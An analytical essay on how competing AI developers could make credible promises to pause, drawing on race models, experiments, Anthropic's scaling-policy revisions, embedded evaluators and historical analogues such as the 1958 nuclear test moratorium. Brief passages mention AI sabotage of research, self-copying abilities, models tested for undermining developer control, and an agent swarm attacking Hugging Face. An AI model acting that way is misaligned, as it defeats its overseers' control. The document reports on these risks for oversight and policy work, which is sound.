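*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models a simplified race between two firms that differ only in how far they have progressed. Both know how great the hazard is and what the safety level is. Safety advances at the same speed however much they spend on it, and development costs nothing. Neither firm can bind itself to a promise, so each slows down only while doing so is in its interest.

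*Racing to Ruin* argues that any number of firms, not just two, can hold each other back, provided that each sees immediately when another stops. At a certain level of danger, the last firm still racing would rather stop than extend its lead. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it can stop, confident that the last will follow. The same reasoning applies to every firm before it.

When firms compete without such reassurance, how many there are can matter a great deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories choosing how much of their computing power to spend on research during a "takeoff" to far more capable AI.

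| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two race | 28 months | 53% |
| Laboratories coordinate, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Laboratories coordinate without that limit | 69 months | 6% |

The absolute figures depend heavily on assumptions. The paper sets the research share of three racing laboratories at 50 percent and fits the strength of competition to match that share, so the 75 percent figure is not a forecast. The differences between rows are more informative. Adding a third competitor does more damage than adding a fourth and a fifth, and a coordinated delay of a year removes less than half of the danger.

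### Promises with penalties

Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold each other back only by threatening to race. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), players can also make pledges that carry a penalty if broken. They race in pairs over about 100 rounds for a large prize, and in each round either take safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them is cheaper and, in the main example, makes a player 1.5 times as fast, but the player may then lose everything.

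If the risk of that loss is below about 33 percent, the players are better off as a group when everyone skips the precautions. If it is above about 78 percent, they tend to choose safety on their own. Between those levels, safety would be better for the group, but players drift towards skipping the precautions.

Before the race, each player can offer to commit to safety. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. If a player then breaks it, either the other player or an outside institution punishes them by slowing them down. Players who decline the pledge can take risks without punishment.

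Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. When the risk was in the lower part of the dilemma range, the most common strategy was to offer the pledge, keep it if the other player also pledged, punish players who broke theirs, and skip the precautions against anyone who refused to pledge. Refusing gave no advantage against these players, because they did not take the precautions that would have let a refuser overtake them. Their pledge was a competitor-contingent commitment with a penalty for breaking it. Always acting safely without a pledge, the closest strategy to a unilateral commitment, prevailed only when the risk was higher.

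How well punishment worked depended on how much it slowed the punisher as well as the cheat. In one version, it cut the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's by 0.3. When the punisher had to lose as much speed as the cheat, more players skipped precautions in the dilemma range, and some made pledges they meant to break.

Making the pledge voluntary also had an advantage. When players could punish any risk-taker with little loss to themselves, whether or not that player had pledged to avoid risks, they suppressed risk-taking even where the danger was low and the group would have gained from moving faster. When the pledge was voluntary, players who openly declined it kept taking risks in those low-danger races.

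The weak point is the punishment, because it is hard to see how one AI company could cut a rival's development speed by two-thirds for breaking a pledge. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a company's public reputation might work as a punishment, and that legal contracts could enforce the agreements. Their model is also limited to pledges between two players, and a disaster in it hurts only the player who took the risk.

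### People in a simulated race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a similar race with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a technology company competing against a stranger's. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

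In each round, two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When an Unsafe player faced a Safe one, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player earned 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

However, only the winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

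From the second round on, people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent. The difference between these groups was practically zero (Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations, was −0.03), although the researchers had preregistered a prediction that the 90 percent group would play more safely. The 10 percent group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a modest difference from the other two (d of 0.34 and 0.32), but the researchers added this group after seeing how the first participants had behaved. A separate gambling task, meant to measure each person's appetite for risk, did not predict their choices.

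The rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player would do. A player's odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. This is consistent with the idea that restraint depends on what the other side does, and with many earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 26 percent lower for each step of lead, but this result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and did not reach it in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates show the opposite relationship. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they caution that the patterns do not establish causation.

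The experiment's payoffs also show why it matters whether restraint is conditional. Suppose each player must choose to be always Safe or always Unsafe, and the race lasts its expected nine rounds. Two Safe players get 59 points each. If one switches to Unsafe, that player wins the race, and their expected payoff is 121.6 points times their chance of avoiding a setback. When the maximum risk is above about 0.515, this comes to less than 59 points, so neither player gains by switching.

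Two Unsafe players each expect 68 points multiplied by one minus the maximum risk. A player who switches to Safe alone loses the race and gets only 5.4 points, so both stay Unsafe unless the maximum risk exceeds about 0.921. When the maximum risk is between 0.515 and 0.921, all-safe and all-unsafe play are both stable, as in the assurance game.

That result disappears once players can react to each other. A player can play Unsafe in the first round and then copy the rival's previous move. Against a rival who always plays Safe, this player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize at little risk, so always playing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium among the four strategies the researchers considered is to start Safe and then copy the rival, and two players who do this stay Safe throughout. With a maximum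 risk of 60 percent, even this reciprocity is not enough, and the players end up playing Unsafe.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race in August 2026 with language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The seven models compared ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

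Individual models also behaved much more uniformly than people did. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, but every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into one of two. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent, but more than half of its sequences fitted none of the patterns.

Small changes in the instructions could affect the models' choices more than anything in the game. When the researchers described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse, models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. Among human players, measured appetite for risk had made almost no difference.

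It is also unclear how well some models followed the race. The researchers checked this in detail for only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. Larger models may do much better, but a sensible-looking move does not prove that the model understood its consequences.

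Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither model's rate rose steadily as players were added. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players, so these trials cannot isolate the effect of competition. They help somewhat in predicting how AI agents might act in a contest, but they are weak evidence about the people who run AI companies.

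### From games to companies

The human experiment is only a little closer to the real case. Its players were strangers competing for £2 over about nine rounds, and they could not talk, make promises or call in a regulator. Company leaders can do all three, and they also answer to boards and investors.

The experiment also differs from an AI race in who bears the danger. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so falling behind kept a player safe. If a company loses control of a powerful AI, its slower rivals may suffer along with everyone else, which gives them more reason to hold back than the participants had.

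The theoretical models have a different problem, since nobody can measure their inputs. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model of rival states has two players who make a single all-or-nothing choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* improves on this by letting firms adjust their speed over time, but it requires them to agree on the hazard and on how far safety has progressed, and real developers disagree about both. In the numerical example, a company that put the hazard at 0.05 would want to race even if its rival, which put it at 0.2, was ready to pace. Nobody can therefore use the cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.25 to determine whether today's developers could sustain a pause.

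The mechanisms are more credible than the numbers because they do not depend on exact values. A company can respond to a rival's breach only if it finds out in time, and a secret head start is more valuable the longer it lasts. The case for reciprocity is also fairly strong, since reciprocity appears both in the theory and in how people actually played. This favours a conditional promise to hold back as long as rivals do over an unconditional one, at least where the danger is too small to make a company stop alone.

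Reciprocity is risky, though, because a company that responds to every apparent breach will sometimes respond to a false alarm. Under the harshest threat in Fudenberg and Koh's paper, a single departure from pacing sets off a race that never ends. The firms in the paper see each other's released capabilities without error, but real developers would have to judge from rumours, hiring, chip purchases and occasional product launches whether a rival had broken its commitment.

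## What makes a promise to pause believable?

A developer could believe a rival's promise to pause if it met four conditions: outsiders can recognise the event that triggers the pause, they can see whether the company then pauses, breaking the promise would hurt the company more than it helped, and the company cannot rewrite the promise when it becomes inconvenient.

Scaling policies do not fully meet any of these conditions. The biggest improvement so far is in what outsiders can see, because Anthropic began letting independent evaluators work inside the company in 2026.

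### Recognising the trigger

Anyone can check whether a deadline has passed, but it is much harder to check whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, so developers rely on tests that stand in for the real thing. A model that cannot answer basic questions about pathogens is probably not much of a threat. But a model that answers them all may still not help a novice succeed in a laboratory, so the tests then neither establish danger nor rule it out.

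In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them, although it had not established that the model had done so.

The wording of a promise determines what a company must do when tests are inconclusive. The company can carry on if it promised to stop once tests establish danger, but not if it promised to stop unless tests rule danger out. Anthropic chose the stricter approach in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. However, it also stopped specifying the tests in advance, because its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve beforehand. Outsiders therefore had to judge the company's argument without an agreed result to check it against. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that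 one developer's view of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

The problem is especially hard for models that speed up AI research, because they could help build their successors faster than anyone can make those successors safe. Benchmarks reveal little once models score close to the maximum, and people are poor judges of how much faster AI makes them. *wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong post, quotes a critic who noted that all of Anthropic's tests of this ability were near that point. The company's heaviest users of AI reported a median twofold speed-up. The critic suspected they were exaggerating, but also saw very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration.

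METR raised similar problems with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which explained how dangerous Anthropic thought its models were. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected to the sample size, level of detail and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

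A company may also prefer not to find out that its model is dangerous enough to require a pause. Under Anthropic's earlier policies, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI explains that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, which could mislead the public about the danger. Anthropic gave this as a reason for revising the policy in 2026.

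This can happen without anyone lying, because managers in the grey zone can ask for one more test or choose the more reassuring reading of an ambiguous result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. An escape clause creates a similar temptation, because a company that wants to use it has to argue that its model adds little to the danger from its rivals' models.

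The incentive makes a company's silence less reassuring. Suppose outsiders think there is a 40 percent chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and they trust the company never to declare a crossing falsely. Silence should lower their estimate to 6 percent if they expect the company to declare 90 percent of real crossings, but only to 32 percent if they expect it to declare 30 percent.

### Who can rewrite the promise?

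Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it, but does not need the Trust's agreement. Anthropic must record what changed and publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so competitors may get no advance notice.

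Anthropic revised the policy three times before 2026. These are some of the commitments it dropped or loosened, with the reasons it gave in its changelog:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Early signs that a model can survive and copy itself lead to more testing, but no longer trigger level 3 safeguards | Abilities at that level do not call for those safeguards |
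| October 2024 | Anthropic can go six months between full tests instead of three | The shorter interval left too little time for thorough testing |
| October 2024 | Tests no longer need a fixed sixfold safety margin | The science is too immature to set a precise margin |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer has to define tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels |
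| May 2025 | The level 3 security standard covers fewer threats from insiders | Theft by the few employees capable of it would not add much risk |

Anthropic also added commitments. The October 2024 version introduced the threshold for AI research and more internal criticism of safety assessments. The March 2025 version added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction.

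One important change is missing from the changelog. According to GovAI, the original escape clause applied only in an extreme emergency. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. The new clause covered a much more ordinary situation, in which a competitor is less careful. A rival that had read only the summary of changes could have missed this change.

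Critics objected to the timing of the May 2025 change. The security standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic extended the exclusion to attacks by all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It argued that the main biological danger came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats its safeguards than through theft. For AI research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require stealing the weights.

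Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened its standard just before announcing that it had met it. He added that outsiders did not know how many employees the exclusion covered. Anthropic's reasoning may well be right, but a company struggling to meet its own standard could make the same change and give the same explanation.

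A completely fixed promise would keep a developer from correcting its mistakes. Anthropic calls its policy a living document, and some of what it wrote in 2023 relied on tests and fears that turned out to be poor guides. A developer could leave room for corrections and still reassure its rivals, for instance by giving several months' notice before weakening a commitment, applying the weaker version only to later models, or requiring the consent of an independent body.

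### Evaluators inside the company

A rival also needs to know what the company is doing. Under the February 2026 policy, Anthropic had to get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covered an extremely capable model and the company had removed important information from the public version. In other cases, GovAI wrote, the company would be "grading its own homework". Anthropic's leadership decided whether the conditions for outside review applied.

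Anthropic went further in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic was keeping its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and urged governments to require other frontier developers to do the same.

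The case for such access became stronger in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and the risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit if companies accepted this argument. But the argument applies even more clearly to pauses, since testing a released model cannot show whether the company has stopped training the next one.

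Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members, with company equipment, a place to work and the use of internal tools.

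The team also has more freedom to publish than METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an earlier engagement in which METR's reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto their review or remove any part of it, although it did neither. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the new arrangement, although it can still remove some sensitive information.

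OpenAI soon promised to match Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that Sam Altman pledged employee-level access on 12 September. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

What OpenAI has done so far is more limited. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors:

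| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

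The Apollo Research and Transluce pilots with OpenAI are separate investigations with limited access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The assessors can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

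NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short, although he welcomes it and considers the assessors well chosen. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI quickly pledged to match Anthropic's commitment, but the pilot only partly does so.

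### What METR found at Anthropic

The first major test of the new access came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

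METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

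METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at the company saw early signs that it might soon.

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

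There was also disagreement over whether Anthropic had crossed a higher threshold, for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the July 2026 version of the policy sets two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued that it already had.

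A threshold of two falls well within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so even when a trigger is stated as a number, it can be unclear whether it has been met. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. By then, crossing a threshold no longer committed the company to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The declaration therefore fits the idea that companies are more willing to admit danger when the consequences for them are smaller, but METR's findings may also have made it harder for Anthropic to delay the declaration.

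Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible. Without that evidence, though, a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic has to trust METR as well.

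Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this. Such a check would be very useful for verifying a promise of pacing, which means slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. METR did see figures for the computing power used in different kinds of training. If evaluators continue to receive that data, they should be able to tell whether a company that claims to have paused has stopped its large training runs.

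### Does exposure cost enough?

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gained 1 by breaking its word after its rival had paused. If it loses 2 when caught, cheating leaves it worse off on average once the chance of discovery is above 50 percent. If it loses only 0.5, it gains by cheating even when discovery is certain. Evaluators make discovery more likely, but someone else has to impose a large enough loss to deter cheating.

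Anthropic's policy does not penalize the company for breaking its commitments, but it protects staff who report violations and gives most staff access to the full risk reports. If Anthropic confirms a violation that creates a serious safety risk, it must inform its board, but it can choose whether to tell the public.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. He also doubts METR's independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks many of these relationships would disqualify a financial auditor.

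Amodei's comparison with banking is weak on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's permission. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. During the November assessment, one member of its team also discussed a job at Anthropic and received an offer. That person turned it down, METR disclosed the matter, and a colleague without the conflict checked the work.

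The case for evaluators is that exposing a broken promise can itself penalize the company. Customers may leave, governments may investigate, and employees may refuse to work there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers some support for the point about employees. He asks new recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they rejected, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei heads Anthropic and is describing his own strategy, but competition for researchers is intense enough to make the effect believable.

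GovAI also thought that Anthropic would have faced heavy public scrutiny, and possibly action by regulators, if it had released a model without the safeguards it had promised. Anthropic did lose some people's trust when it withdrew the unilateral promise in February 2026, but a company might accept that loss if the alternative was to fall behind for months.

METR's work at Anthropic supports part of the case for evaluators. METR publicly disagreed with the company that had given it access, on a subject outsiders knew very little about. It could also disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, which gives other people something to act on. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. A company that expelled its evaluators would attract similar attention.

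Gyges goes too far in dismissing the arrangement, but he is right that METR cannot make Anthropic stop. The threat of exposure is most likely to restrain a company that depends on its reputation for safety, as Anthropic does when it recruits. It is weaker against a developer whose staff and customers care mainly about having the best model, unless the law adds a penalty.

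## What happened when other industries and states promised first?

Governments and companies outside AI have often promised restraint, hoping that others would follow. In 2007, the European Union offered to cut its emissions further if other countries made comparable efforts. Half a century earlier, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and challenged its rivals to do the same. American chemical companies promised through their trade association to behave better, and the operators of nuclear power plants agreed to inspect one another.

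### Europe's climate offer

In March 2007, EU leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They also offered to raise the cut to 30 percent as part of a global agreement, if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately (Council of the European Union, *Presidency Conclusions*, 2007).

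The offer's main test was the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, where the EU wanted a binding treaty. Groen, Niemann and Oberthür (2012), in *The EU as a Global Leader?*, conclude that the EU achieved hardly any of its goals there. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa largely determined the final text, which was not binding. The following May, the European Commission judged in its *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) that the conditions for 30 percent were "clearly not met", and the EU never raised its 2020 target.

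Several other countries made offers of the same kind, which the UNFCCC's *Compilation of economy-wide emission reduction targets to be implemented by Parties* (2014) lists:

| | Fixed cut by 2020 | Cut offered if others act |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 20% | 30% |
| Switzerland | 20% | 30% |
| Liechtenstein | 20% | 30% |
| Norway | 30% | 40% |
| New Zealand | 5% | 10–20% |
| Australia (from 2000 levels) | 5% | 15% or 25% |

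Switzerland's conditions are worded almost exactly like the EU's. These governments may have copied the EU or reached the same formula for their own reasons, but at most they matched its stated policy. By May 2014, none had told the UN that it was moving to its higher figure, and each was waiting for the others.

### When a conditional offer can work

*Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) studies conditional promises in a laboratory game. One leader and three followers decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits them all, and the leader promises to contribute more if the followers do.

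This example, which uses invented numbers rather than the experiment's, shows how the promise could work. Each player has 10 points, and every point contributed to the fund returns half a point to each of the four players. A follower who contributes 5 points gets back 2.5 and loses the other 2.5. Suppose the leader promises to contribute all 10 of its points if every follower contributes 5. The leader's contribution would be worth 5 points to each follower, so a follower can expect to gain by contributing if it thinks there is a better than even chance that the other followers will contribute and the leader will keep its word. If each of the leader's points were worth only 0.2 to a follower, the promise would be worth 2 points, which is less than the 2.5 a follower loses by contributing, so contributing would not be worthwhile even with complete trust.

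Helland and colleagues tested both parts of this reasoning in an experiment. They found that a conditional promise may raise contributions if it is credible and if carrying it out makes a substantial difference to the followers. However, each factor had a significant effect only when the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains.

Europe's offer was weak on the first two counts. The EU produced about 13 percent of the world's emissions in 2005, and the extra cut amounted to roughly 1.4 percent of the global total. That gave China and the United States little reason to change course. Underdal and colleagues (2012), in *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, estimated that a cut by one major emitter makes cuts cheaper for the others, but apparently not by enough to change policy significantly.

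The offer was also hard to believe because EU governments disagreed about it in public. Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands supported deeper cuts, while Italy and Poland led the opposition. A country that met the conditions could not be sure that the EU would then make the deeper cuts.

Australia promised to cut emissions by more than 5 percent if other countries met its conditions, but its government also decided whether they had. The Climate Change Authority, the government's official adviser, found in its *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* (2014) that the conditions for going beyond 5 percent had been met, though it was unclear whether those for 15 percent had. The government kept its target at 5 percent anyway, as the International Business Times' *Australia Not Committing To 15% Carbon Emission Reduction Target Despite CCA Review* reports. An AI developer that decides for itself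 whether its rivals are being careful enough would be just as free not to act on its promise.

### Setting an example instead

The fixed 20 percent was a different kind of leadership, in which the leader simply acts first. *Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) combined the results of experiments in which one member of a group contributes to a common fund before the rest decide. Groups with such a leader contributed persistently more than groups in which everyone chose at once.

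Outside the laboratory, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, surveyed more than 10,000 people in major emitting countries and told them about hypothetical pledges by other countries. Conditional pledges did not make people want larger cuts at home. Unconditional pledges did, but only slightly, and only when the pledge went further than the respondent already wanted. Aklin and colleagues suggest that a conditional pledge may look like a lack of commitment.

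These results are compatible with those of the experiment by Helland and colleagues. The followers in that experiment stood to gain directly if they met the leader's condition, while the survey respondents were only giving an opinion. A government or company negotiating over its own interests is more like the followers, but if it has to answer to voters or staff, their opinions may also put pressure on it.

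By holding back the extra 10 points, Europe may also have done less than it could afford. The recession had cut emissions, and the European Commission lowered its estimate of what the 20 percent target would cost in 2020 from €70 billion to €48 billion. It put the cost of a 30 percent target at €81 billion, only €11 billion more than its original estimate for 20 percent. EU emissions in 2020 were 31 percent below their 1990 level, according to preliminary figures from the European Environment Agency that exclude Britain. The pandemic accounts for much of the drop that year, but the same figures imply that emissions were already about 23 percent below the 1990 level in 2019.

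Frontier AI has some advantages over this case. About a dozen companies matter, compared with nearly 200 countries, and a pause by the leading developer could remove a much larger share of the danger than Europe's extra cut would have. But AI companies cannot easily see whether a rival is training a model, whereas countries publish their emissions every year.

The sacrifice may also be greater for an AI company. The European Commission estimated that a 30 percent emissions cut by the EU alone would reduce output by about 1 percent in most energy-intensive industries, provided they kept their free emission permits. A company that stops releasing models has no comparable protection and could lose far more of its business.

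### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It reserved the right to resume if they continued. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one in the Pacific, so the Soviet Union gave up little by stopping then. The United States and Britain went ahead with their tests.

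That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a worldwide network of monitoring stations could detect all but the smallest explosions. On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of treaty negotiations, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. Britain made a similar offer. The talks were to open on 31 October, and all three countries hurried to test before then. The United States alone carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the last seven weeks.

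The Soviet Union then tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but that it would continue not to test for the time being. None of the three countries tested again for almost three years. If the United States had treated those two tests as the end of the arrangement, as a player following the harshest strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model would, the moratorium would have lasted less than a week.

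The arrangement never became a formal agreement. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, promising only to give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and did so two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests that autumn, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States began testing again, underground, within two weeks of the first Soviet test.

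A test series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been getting ready while it was still observing the moratorium. The other side could detect an explosion but was much less likely to see the preparations. In March 1962, President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

Even so, the moratorium contributed to the treaty that followed. The Geneva talks had established which tests each side could detect from a distance. A small underground explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, which the Soviet government regarded as a cover for spying. In June 1963, Kennedy made another conditional promise, that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Two months later, the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the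 atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

How much the moratorium contributed is uncertain. Public alarm about radioactive fallout was growing, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. But by 1963 they had spent years working out what they could verify, and they could sign quickly once they wanted to.

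Of the four cases, the moratorium best supports the idea that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. But it involved only three countries, which makes it closer to the two-firm models than to an industry of a dozen companies. Those countries could also detect a breach within days. Releasing an AI model is as visible as testing a bomb in the atmosphere, but training one in secret is harder to detect, like a country's preparations for its next series of tests. Evaluators embedded in AI companies would be the equivalent of the inspectors the Soviet government would not accept.

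Nuclear fallout drifted across borders, and a dangerous AI model could also harm people anywhere. But pausing was easier for the nuclear powers in one respect, because they kept the weapons they already had and a pause in testing did not threaten their survival. A developer that pauses may lose its customers.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1988, the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to sign a set of principles and follow codes on subjects such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and preparing for emergencies.

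In its first decade, the programme had little means of enforcement. Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check their reports, and the association did not expel any company for falling short.

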